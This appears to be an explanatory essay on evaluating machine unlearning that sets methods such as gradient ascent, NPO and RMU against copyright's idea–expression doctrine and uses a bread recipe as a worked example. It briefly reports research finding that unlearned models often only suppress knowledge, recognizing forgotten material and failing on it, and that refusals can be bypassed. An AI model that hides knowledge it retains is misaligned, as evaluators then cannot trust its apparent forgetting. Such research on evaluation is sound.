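# Separating learned concepts from memorized expression when evaluating machine unlearning

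## What unlearning is meant to remove and how success is usually measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular data, knowledge or abilities from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Interest grew after European privacy law gave people a right to have their data erased. Interest now also comes from copyright disputes and the worry that chatbots could help someone build a weapon.

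Much of the difficulty is defining success. Suppose a language model was trained on a chemistry textbook and could once continue a certain page word for word from its opening line. After unlearning, it no longer can, but it still answers the exercises at the end of the chapter and predicts how the reaction on that page would go with a compound the book never mentions. The model has lost the expression, which is the page's wording. It has evidently kept the concept, which is the fact or method that stays the same when the wording changes, and the capability, which is what the model can do with the concept on problems it has not seen.

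A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly at each step so that the token that actually comes next in the training text becomes more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning.

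A database keeps each record in a known place, so one can be deleted without changing the others. A model's weights don't store training examples separately. Training on a single sentence slightly changes many weights, and countless other sentences change the same ones. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can cleanly locate one training example in the weights and delete it. A developer can instead remove the example from the training data and train a new model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a network produced unlearning just as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the target.

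Unlearning methods therefore work from examples. The forget set contains the examples the model should lose, such as the textbook page or a person's emails. The retain set contains examples used to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. In theory it is all the remaining training data, but in practice it is often a modest sample. Some requests name a whole entity, such as a person or a book. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers usually handle these requests by assembling texts about the entity and using them as the forget set. This can change the task in a way that is easy to miss, because the assembled texts may not be the ones the model learned from.

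An unlearned model is usually compared with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large commercial model is far too expensive, so researchers set up small cases where they can afford it. The best known is the benchmark *TOFU* (2024), which uses 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. One model is fine-tuned on all the authors and then has to unlearn some of them, while the reference model is fine-tuned without those authors.

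### What people want gone

Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand erasure of their personal data, and researchers commonly interpret it as applying to trained models, though this is still disputed. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which prompted a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Someone who never consented to the use of their data may want its influence removed from the model, whatever the model outputs, while someone whose address keeps appearing in conversations mainly wants that to stop.

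Copyright holders have a narrower claim, at least in the United States, where the law protects the form of a work but not its facts and ideas. When the goal is safety, the target is the knowledge itself, and the wording hardly matters. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. They argue that training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge available to anyone who gets past the refusal, whereas a model without the knowledge can't reveal it.

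In the textbook case, success depends on why the page is being removed. A model that explains the chemistry without reciting the page may be all the publisher can ask for if its objection is to verbatim copying, but the same result achieves almost nothing if the page describes how to make a nerve agent.

### Removal and suppression

Cooper and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both now called "unlearning". Removal takes the target's influence out of the weights. Suppression makes the target less likely to appear in the outputs, though traces of it may remain in the weights. An output filter is the clearest example of suppression because it doesn't change the weights.

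Achieving removal or suppression does not guarantee the other. After suppression, the information can remain in the weights and appear in response to a prompt nobody tested. After removal, a model can still produce what its developer took out. For example, even if every document containing a certain phone number is deleted from the training data, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still generate that number. Cooper and colleagues add that removal only works on identifiable pieces of training data. It is not obvious how to apply it to something like "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", which a model may piece together from many harmless chemistry texts.

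Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would go further and reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified forget set, judged against the retrained reference. Refusal training, fact editing and topic suppression would all need other names. They have a point, because researchers can promise deletion in a paper's introduction and then measure only whether the model stops producing the material. But the broader use of the term is well established, and to interpret a result, readers need to know which of the two goals the researchers tested.

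### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training makes the text in the training data more probable; gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. In symbols, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $F$ is the forget set and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Jang and colleagues introduced the approach for specific passages in language models. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model did no better on it than on text it had never seen, by two measures: how many ten-token runs of the passage it reproduced, and how often its top guess for the next token was right. Both concern wording. A model could meet them and keep every fact in the passage.

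Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability, which has no lower bound. Training therefore keeps pushing at full strength after the answer has become extremely improbable, and this affects the rest of the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse", in which general ability drops towards zero and the outputs turn to gibberish. Adding a term that trains on the retain set helps, but in their experiments it did not prevent the collapse.

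Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a brake on the push. It compares the answer's current probability with its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and multiplies each gradient-ascent step by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer has become a hundred times less probable, $W$ is about 0.02 and NPO has almost stopped lowering the probability. With a smaller $\beta$ this slowdown comes later, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. On *TOFU*, with a tenth of the authors to forget, NPO combined with a retain-set term was the only method Zhang and colleagues tried that passed a statistical comparison with the retrained reference while keeping most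 of the model's general ability. This is a real improvement on gradient ascent, but passing means only that the comparison found no significant difference in one statistic, the relative probability of right and wrong answers.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes at each layer on the way to its output. Li and colleagues developed the approach for hazardous knowledge: push the activations away from their normal values on hazardous text, and hold them near those values on harmless text. Ren and colleagues give the loss as

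$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\big\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the activations at a chosen layer in the changed and the original model, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two terms. When the changed model processes a hazardous text, its later layers receive something close to noise.

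Researchers disagree about whether these methods remove knowledge or suppress it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention, listing gradient ascent and NPO as removal and RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation. The two accounts are closer than these labels suggest, because Ren and colleagues also conclude that gradient ascent suppresses in practice. Two of the findings they collect are fairly persuasive evidence of suppression. When researchers put a question from the forget set next to an ordinary question, the unlearned model failed the ordinary one too. Inside an unlearned model, questions from the forget set also formed a separate cluster, while retained questions and questions the model had never seen stayed close together. A model that had lost the material should treat it like anything else it has never seen,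 but this one had apparently learned to recognize the material and respond by failing.

### The usual test, and what passes it

The most common sign of success is that the model fails to give the reference answer to questions about the forget set. Yoon and colleagues list the usual ways to score this: the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer (often measured with ROUGE), their similarity in meaning, or the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Lower scores count as better forgetting.

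Without a retrained reference, nobody knows how low the score should be. A model that never saw the forget set will often score above zero because it can get an answer partly right from general knowledge or a sensible guess. A model that refuses every question can score lower than that. *TOFU* supplies a reference, but several later papers used its questions and left the reference out.

At least three different states produce a low score. In the first, the concept is gone, and the model answers fluently but wrongly, like a model that never learned it. The retrained reference model in *TOFU* is in this state by construction, because the authors left out of its training data are invented and appear in no other text. In the second, the model has lost only the wording, or only the response to a direct question, and other prompts or methods can still recover the concept. In the third, the model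 is broken or refuses to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" about the forget set tended to say it about commonsense questions as well.

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) found that two of these states produced nearly the same score. They tried to make two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, forget Elon Musk. They used both direct questions and indirect ones, which described him by one fact without naming him and asked which other fact was true of the same person. They kept only the indirect questions that the original model had answered correctly, so each model started at 100% on them.

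| | Qwen3-8B after NPO | Llama-3-8B after gradient ascent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with reference answers (ROUGE), before and after | 0.311 → 0.112 | 0.288 → 0.099 |
| Indirect questions still correct | 64.9% | 38.9% |
| Reasoning traces that name Musk | 92.2% | 0% |
| Questions on related people still correct | 75.8% | 48.4% |

The two models performed similarly on the direct test, but Qwen still identified the person in question, usually by name, and used the information it had retained about him. Llama had lost its information about Musk and about half of its information about his neighbours, and its prediction of ordinary text had become much worse. The contrast is not clean, because Qwen also lost the ability to answer about a quarter of the neighbouring questions, and some of its failures on Musk probably reflect general damage to the model. The experiment also has no retrained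 reference model. Its forget set was 300 question-and-answer pairs generated by another AI model, so the results are evidence about whether a model has lost information about a person, but provide little evidence about whether a method can delete training data.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a level between suppression and true forgetting, where the knowledge has weakened inside the model but has not disappeared.

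Telling these states apart takes several kinds of evidence. Prompting a model with the opening of a passage shows whether the wording survives. Asking for the same content in different words shows whether the concept survives, and asking in another language can too. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that a test in one language overstates forgetting if the information remains recoverable in another. Questions on neighbouring topics show whether unlearning has damaged related knowledge or caused blanket refusal. Testing for a capability requires new questions, because a model can fail the old ones and keep the skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning copied without permission, which then fails every problem in the copied set but remains just as good at mathematics. A little further training can show whether lost material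 comes back faster than a model could learn it for the first time, which would suggest that it was suppressed rather than removed. All of these results are easier to interpret alongside a retrained reference model, or the nearest practical substitute, because a model that never saw a given textbook page may have learned the same chemistry from another book.

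## How copyright law separates an idea from its expression

American courts have been deciding since the nineteenth century which parts of a book belong to its author and which anyone may use. They count much more than exact wording as expression, which in a novel can include the plot and the characters. A model could therefore stop reproducing a novel's text entirely and still produce material that belongs to the author.

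### The statute and the bookkeeping case

Section 102 of the federal copyright statute (Title 17 of the U.S. Code) separates ideas from their expression. Subsection (a) protects "original works of authorship" once they exist in some lasting form. Subsection (b) excludes from that protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" in a work, however the author describes or illustrates it. Congress meant subsection (b) to restate a distinction the courts already drew, according to the House committee report reprinted in the U.S. Code.

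The list leaves out facts, but courts treat them the same way. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* groups facts with ideas and gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as its example.

The Supreme Court had drawn the line a century earlier in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had written a book explaining his bookkeeping system, with blank forms to show how it worked. The system did the same job as double-entry bookkeeping, but its columns and headings put a whole day, week or month on one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books that used much the same system, with different headings and the columns in a different order. Selden's widow sued Baker and won in the lower court.

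Her argument had some force, because nobody could use the system without ruled lines and headings much like Selden's. Those lines and headings were in the copyrighted book, so on her view anyone who used the system copied the book.

 

In Baker v. Selden (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book covers its explanation of a method but doesn't stop others from using the method. Justice Bradley gave the example of a doctor who publishes a book about a new medicine. The doctor has the exclusive right to print the book, but needs a patent for the exclusive right to make and sell the medicine. The Patent Office grants one only after examining whether the invention is new, and a copyright that covered the method would give the same monopoly without that examination. People may also copy the book's diagrams to use the method if they can't use it without them.

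Bradley also limited this freedom by saying that another teaching book would infringe if it explained the system in the same words or illustrations. So a chemist may run a reaction described in a textbook, and a teacher may explain it in new words, but a rival publisher may not reprint the page.

Primary Sources on Copyright, a historical archive, places the case in a period when copyright was expanding. When copyright was only a right to reprint a text, it was narrow enough to need no other limit. As lawyers tried to extend it, judges had to develop other limits, including the distinction between idea and expression.

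### Facts, and the telephone directory

The Supreme Court case *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) concerned a telephone directory. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings, about 7,700 in all, to Feist, which was compiling a directory of 46,878 listings for a much larger area. Feist used them anyway. Its staff checked the entries and added street addresses to many, but 1,309 were still identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

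Feist had plainly copied, but it won because copyright requires originality, which means that the author created the material independently and with at least a little creativity. Facts don't meet this requirement because people discover them rather than create them. Justice O'Connor gave the example of census takers, who discover the size of a population. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had rewarded the effort of collecting facts.

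A collection of facts can still be original in its selection and arrangement. O'Connor called the protection for such a collection "thin" because a competitor may copy all the facts, but not their selection and arrangement. Prose about facts gets more protection. She cited an earlier case about President Ford's memoirs, in which the Court had held that others could repeat the bare history but not Ford's subjective portraits of public figures.

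### How far up a story the protection goes

A writer could describe Selden's system in many ways without changing it. A play's content is harder to separate from the way its author tells it. Judge Learned Hand faced this problem in the Second Circuit's *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930).

In the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, the son of a well-off Jewish widower secretly marries an Irish Catholic and introduces her to his father as Jewish. Her father, just as fierce about religion, arrives from California during a second wedding, this time conducted by a rabbi. Both fathers disown the couple, then reconcile a year later over their twin grandchildren. In the film *The Cohens and The Kellys*, the children of two poor, constantly feuding neighbouring families also marry in secret. The Jewish father believes he has inherited a fortune, learns that it belongs to the Irish father, and walks through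 the rain to give it up. The two men agree to share it.

Hand began by rejecting a test based on wording alone, since a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. Litman (2015), in *Silent Similarity*, points out that many early cases had to resolve how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words, a puzzle that lawyers have since forgotten. A measure of shared phrases could not detect that kind of infringement.

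Hand's alternative was to think of a work as a series of descriptions, each more general than the last because it leaves out more of the incident. For the play, the series might run like this:

1. The full script.
2. An account of every scene, including the priest who arrives too late to stop the wedding.
3. Two religious zealots oppose their children's marriage and make peace over the grandchildren.
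4. An Irish and a Jewish father quarrel, their children marry, a grandchild arrives and the families make up.
5. The title.

Copyright protection stops somewhere along the series, because otherwise the playwright would own her ideas. The film matched the play only at about the fourth level. It had no religious zealotry, and its fathers reconciled through honesty about money. Hand ruled that what the two works shared was too general for anyone to own, and compared it to the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

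In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand thought the distinction between idea and expression should also apply to characters. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a close enough imitation of Malvolio might infringe, but any writer could use a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress. Copyright would therefore give less protection to a character the author had developed less.

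Hand offered no way to find the cut-off. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," he wrote, and thirty years later he still thought that courts would have to decide case by case. He also dismissed a chart in which the playwright matched the characters of the two works by their emotions, because "love" and "anger" were so general that they would match almost anything. An automatic similarity score based on the legal standard would have the same problem, because the result would depend on how generally the works were described.

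### Filtering a work before comparing it

Sixty-two years later, in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the same court, the Second Circuit, turned Hand's series into a procedure for software. A programmer had left Computer Associates for Altai, taking the source code of a program called ADAPTER with him, and used it to write about 30% of Altai's program OSCAR. Altai's president apparently learned of this only when Computer Associates sued.

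Altai then rewrote OSCAR. It locked the ADAPTER code away, excluded the programmer who had copied it, and brought in eight others who had not worked on the earlier version. They worked from a description of the operating-system services the program needed. After about six months, none of the ADAPTER code remained. Altai accepted liability for the old version, at a cost of $364,444, but Computer Associates argued that the new version still copied ADAPTER's structure.

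The Second Circuit agreed that copyright can cover a program's structure as well as its code, so it had to separate the protected part of the structure from the rest. An earlier court had treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. For a dental office program, the idea was "the efficient management of a dental laboratory", which left almost everything else protected. The Second Circuit found this test too crude, since one program can contain many ideas at different levels, and recommended three steps instead.

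In the **abstraction** step, the court applies Hand's series to the program. It starts with the individual instructions, then describes groups of instructions by what they do, then larger groups, until only the program's overall function is left.

**Filtration** removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level. Ideas go, and so does material in the public domain. Two other doctrines remove expression that an author had little freedom to vary:

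- *Merger* applies when there is essentially only one way, or only a few ways, to express an idea. Protecting the expression would then give its author the idea as well. In one case a court refused to protect the rules of a sweepstakes because it could not separate their wording from the contest itself.
- *Stock scenes*, or *scènes à faire*, are elements that are standard for a subject. When several works about the Hindenburg disaster all had German beer halls and people shouting "Heil Hitler", the Second Circuit found no infringement in those similarities, because such scenes are routine in stories about Nazi Germany.

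Software has equivalents of both. Efficiency may limit a programmer to one or two workable designs, and the hardware or the customer's industry may dictate other design choices. The court added that two programmers working independently may well arrive at the same efficient design, so finding it in both programs is weak evidence that one copied the other.

The last step is **comparison**. The court decides whether the defendant copied any of the remaining protected material and considers how important the copied part is to the whole program. The Second Circuit upheld the trial judge's finding that the rewritten OSCAR was not substantially similar to ADAPTER.

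Filtration has to come before comparison, because a comparison of the complete works would count the sweepstakes rules and the beer halls as evidence of infringement. Standard measures of word overlap do this because they have no filtration step.

### ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*

On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan applied these ideas to a chatbot, in a lawsuit that authors including George R.R. Martin had brought against OpenAI, partly over what ChatGPT writes about their books. To win such a claim, a copyright owner must show both actual copying and *substantial similarity*, meaning that the copy resembles the protected parts of the original closely enough to infringe. Resemblance without copying is lawful. The Supreme Court noted in *Feist* that two poets who independently write the same poem can each hold a copyright in it.

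OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the claim about outputs. At that stage, a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find infringement if the authors' allegations are true. Stein used the "more discerning observer" test. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) explains that this test sets aside stock themes, stock characters and abstract ideas and compares only what remains. Stein concluded that a jury could find ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel in its plot, setting and characters.

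Stein reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel, according to *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The outline is the more striking example for unlearning because its story was new. A search for copied passages would probably have found nothing, but Stein still thought a jury could see Martin's setting, plot and characters in it.

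The ruling is narrow. Stein examined two outputs closely and wrote that most of the others were "significantly less detailed" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*). He did not decide whether those would infringe or whether fair use would excuse any of them.

Earlier in 2025, in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, Judge Stein had found that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. OpenAI argued that the summaries of novels were no different. Stein answered that the news summaries had repeated only unprotected elements, such as facts, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

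Under *Feist*, copyright does not protect facts because the person who reports them did not create them. A reporter who writes that a bank has failed did not make it fail, whereas Martin invented the execution of Ned Stark. The Second Circuit relied on this difference in *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), where it held that a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed. The court treated the events in the show, which the quiz asked about, as the writers' inventions. The same kind of question can therefore test factual knowledge when it concerns a war and protected expression when it concerns a novel, although a single correct answer about a novel would rarely be enough to infringe.

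In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, calls the ruling a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between idea and expression in fiction. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes his comparison of ChatGPT's summary with other works. The summary condenses a 694-page novel into about 580 words. Wikipedia's plot summary covers much the same events in about 800 words. Stein had likened ChatGPT's summary to those in two earlier infringement cases, but one case involved a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, and the other a set of children's books that retold famous novels.

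Sag is right that the summary is very general on Hand's series. It omits nearly all the incidents in a very long book, and if it infringes, it is hard to see why the Wikipedia article would not, fair use aside. But the summary is far more specific than what the film shared with *Abie's Irish Rose*. It follows named characters through particular events in three storylines, and Hand expressly refused to rule out infringement by plot. Sag reads Stein's opinion as suggesting that short summaries are "very likely infringing". Stein held only that a jury could find similarity in the detailed examples, though he wrote that an observer could "easily" do so.

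### The fair use cases still to come

Even a substantially similar copy is lawful if it is a fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In 2025, two federal judges in California found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training a language model on books was fair use in the cases before them. Neither case involved a claim about infringing outputs, as *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World) notes, but the OpenAI case does.

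OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial in September 2026. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), it accepts for the purposes of the motion that it trained on at least one of the 212 books in dispute. It argues that training extracts "unprotectable statistical patterns" about language, and points out that it judges training by how well a model predicts unseen text. Predicting unseen text well is good evidence that a model has learned something general, but not that it has memorized nothing, since a model can do both.

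OpenAI concedes that a model may memorize a passage that appears many times in the training data, and that nothing in pretraining separates a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage. It lists four countermeasures. Two of them, removing duplicates and adjusting the training procedure, make memorization less likely. The other two suppress memorized text by training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text and by filtering its outputs against a list of sequences that it was prone to repeat in tests.

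The brief also says that OpenAI's expert searched ChatGPT's outputs from 20 million conversations and found 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim passages from the books, the longest of 122 words. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts to try to force the models to continue passages from the books, and the longest match was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. These are OpenAI's figures, though it says the authors' own search found an even lower rate in ordinary conversations. A count of copied wording would miss both of the outputs that Stein discussed. For summaries, OpenAI instead argues that they resemble what anyone can read free online and have not hurt sales.

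OpenAI says a model learns that Frodo Baggins is a hobbit with a magic ring in the same way that it learns John Adams was the second president. This is plausible as an account of training, but it overlooks that the two differ in copyright terms because Tolkien invented Frodo.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to the court in October, Sag (2026) formally supports neither side. He argues that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge this by what models produce under realistic conditions. On that view, the 14 passages from ordinary conversations would matter more than the 1,899 words from millions of deliberate attempts. A publisher worried about what the weights contain would probably care more about the 1,899 words.

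Both sides had filed their final briefs by 24 November 2026, according to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs. The court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

A case about legal research raises the question of originality more directly. Ross Intelligence had trained a search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross on fair use and on 2,243 of the headnotes. He applied *Feist*'s protection for selection to text of only a sentence or two, finding originality even in headnotes that closely followed a judge's words, because an editor had chosen which words mattered. The Third Circuit issued its own decision in the case on 29 September 2026, so Bibas's opinion is no longer the authority to rely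 on.

### Whether the weights are a copy

These disputes concern what a model was trained on or what it produces. In November 2025, two European courts considered whether the model itself can be a copy and reached opposite conclusions.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models hold no copies of particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the lyrics were present in the weights, because they were too long and the outputs matched them too closely for coincidence. It held that this was a reproduction under German law, even though the lyrics were stored as numbers and people needed a machine to read them. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply,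 because keeping whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analysing data.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty argued before the High Court in London that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works.

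The two courts applied different laws, but much of their disagreement comes from the facts. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics nearly intact. The evidence before the London court was that the model in that case stored no copies. Both are trial-level rulings, which higher courts can overturn. Together, they suggest that whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work depends on whether the model has memorized it.

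American law could support the same approach. Under Title 17, a work can exist in a form that people perceive only "with the aid of a machine or device", and the House report adds that the work may be in words, numbers or any other stable form. Storing a passage as numbers is therefore no defence in itself. It is less clear how reliably a model must reproduce the passage, and after how much prompting, before a court should find that the weights contain it.

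## Applying the legal distinction to an unlearned model

The Second Circuit's three steps for comparing software can also guide the testing of an unlearned model. In abstraction, the tester lists what the model could have kept from the forget set, from the exact words up to a general skill. In filtration, they set aside whatever the unlearning request does not cover. In comparison, they test the model for what is left on the list, preferably alongside a retrained reference model.

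A tester should add one step to the plan and check that the model still has the unprotected material, which a court ignores after filtering it out. Without this check, a model that had lost everything would pass. The courts were not thinking about unlearning, so the plan is an extrapolation from their rulings, as are the levels and questions that follow.

### A bread recipe at four levels

Suppose a cookbook contains this recipe, and its author wants a model to unlearn it:

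> Wake a gram of dried yeast in 350 grams of water no warmer than a sleeping cat. Stir in 470 grams of white flour, 10 grams of salt and 30 grams of rye flour, toasted until the kitchen smells of October. Ignore the dough for eighteen hours, as you would a sulking teenager, then bake it in a lidded pot at 230 °C for 45 minutes.

A model trained on the book could have kept the exact wording, the author's way of telling the recipe, the method (its quantities and steps), or the general skill of making dough rise. At each of these levels, it passes an unlearning test if it does no better than a similar model that never saw the book.

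The wording is the easiest to test. The tester gives the model "Wake a gram of dried yeast in" and checks how it continues. If many attempts never produce the rest of the passage, the model can no longer readily reproduce the text, though it may still be able to answer any question about the loaf. Some methods aim for this result. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) sought a model that could still answer questions about Harry Potter without reciting the books.

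To check whether a model still retains the author's descriptions in paraphrase, the tester could ask, "How does this author describe the right temperature for the water, and the way to treat the dough while it rises?" If the model compares the water to a dozing pet and the dough to a moody adolescent, it has kept what the author added to plain directions, even though it repeats almost none of the author's phrases. If it answers "lukewarm, and leave it alone," which any cookbook could have taught it, it passes, meaning that it has lost the author's descriptions as well as the exact words.

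The law treats plain rewording differently from this kind of retelling, as the Seventh Circuit's *Publications International, Limited v. Meredith Corporation* (1996) shows. Meredith had published a book of fifty recipes using Dannon yogurt. A competitor's cookbooks included many of the same dishes under the same titles, with altered ingredient lists and directions. A trial court temporarily banned the competitor from selling books that contained any of 26 recipes, and the Seventh Circuit lifted the ban. It held that a list of ingredients states facts, and that directions for combining them are a procedure, which section 102(b) does not protect. The court limited its decision to these bare recipes. It thought copyright might well protect a recipe whose author wove in reminiscences or musings about the spiritual side of cooking, and the sleeping cat is a modest addition of that kind.

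A good question about the method is "What does this loaf contain besides white flour, water, salt and yeast, and what does the baker do to that ingredient first?" Few models would answer "toasted rye" without having learned the recipe. A question about the salt would be a poor test because 10 grams to 500 grams of flour is a common proportion. A model that passes can no longer reproduce this particular method, but it might be able to generate a similar one.

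Testing the skill of leavening requires a problem that the cookbook doesn't contain, such as "A baker used a tenth of the usual yeast by mistake. Can she save the dough?" (She can, by letting it rise for much longer.) If the model fails a range of such problems but still gives good advice about roasting vegetables, it has lost the capability. If it fails at both, the model may be broken more generally.

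The levels are not independent, because a model with general knowledge of leavening can work out much of the method. For example, it would probably suggest about a gram of yeast for an eighteen-hour rise. General knowledge of baking may therefore be enough to rebuild a method that has been removed from the weights, but it will not bring back the author's images, such as the sleeping cat. This is one reason to expect that removing a method will be harder than removing its expression.

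### What a copyright request and a safety request require

If this bread were dangerous and a safety team wanted the model to be unable to help anyone bake it, the team and the author would want different results from the same tests.

| What the model may have kept | Copyright request | Safety request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact wording | Should go | Should go, because it contains the method |
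| The author's telling, in new words | Should go | Can stay if it leaves out the quantities and steps |
| The quantities and steps | Should stay | Should go |
| The skill of leavening | Should stay | Some of it may have to go |

Both requests require the model to forget the exact wording, but they differ on what else it must forget. A model that retains the cat and the teenager but none of the quantities meets the safety team's request, at least for this recipe, but not the author's. The reverse is true of a model that gives the quantities and steps in flat prose.

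The reversal arises because Section 102(b) excludes methods from copyright protection, and those methods are what a safety team most wants to remove. According to an older U.S. Copyright Office factsheet, copyright also does not protect mere lists of ingredients in formulas, compounds or prescriptions. A tester who applied copyright's filtration step to a safety request would therefore discard the target material before testing began.

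Copyright law doesn't require a developer to preserve the method listed under "should stay", but it gives the author no claim to have it removed, and everyone else has an interest in keeping it. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) makes this part of a benchmark: after a takedown, a model should stop producing text that closely resembles a blocked work but still answer questions about the facts in it.

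Four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, did badly on the second requirement when applied to a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned on news articles. On questions about the blocked articles, the model's word overlap with the correct answers fell from a score of 40.5 to between 16.9 and 28.3. It fell about as far on news articles that nobody had asked to block, so the methods were probably doing general damage rather than targeting the facts in the blocked ones. The model and methods are old now, and the size of the loss may not carry over to newer ones. The experiment still shows why the tester has to check what should stay, because the model with the worst factual score would have looked like one of the best if judged only by how little it copied.

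Deciding how much to remove is harder for a safety request. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues think that removing all of high school chemistry, to stop a model from deriving toxic molecules from it, would probably go too far. They also consider a user who already has a dangerous recipe and needs help only with the parts they don't understand. In the bread example, this would be someone who has the cookbook open and asks why the dough is flat. A model that no longer contained the recipe but retained knowledge of leavening could still explain the problem.

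### Formulas and short pieces of code

The four levels are easy to separate for bread because there are many ways to write about it. They become harder to separate in cases of merger, where an idea can be expressed in only one or two ways. Copyright Alliance's *Are Recipes and Cookbooks Protected by Copyright?* applies the doctrine to recipes and explains that a simple list of ingredients is so closely tied to the idea of the dish that there is hardly any other way to express it.

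The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* includes a recipe for caesar salad dressing with eleven ingredients and three terse steps. The first step is to puree the anchovies, garlic, mustard and egg yolks. The Office would refuse to register the recipe because its instructions contain too little creative authorship. A model that had learned how to make the dressing and explained it briefly would produce text very like the original.

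A chemical equation is a purer case. When baking soda gets hot in the oven, it gives off carbon dioxide:

$$2\,\mathrm{NaHCO_3} \rightarrow \mathrm{Na_2CO_3} + \mathrm{H_2O} + \mathrm{CO_2}$$

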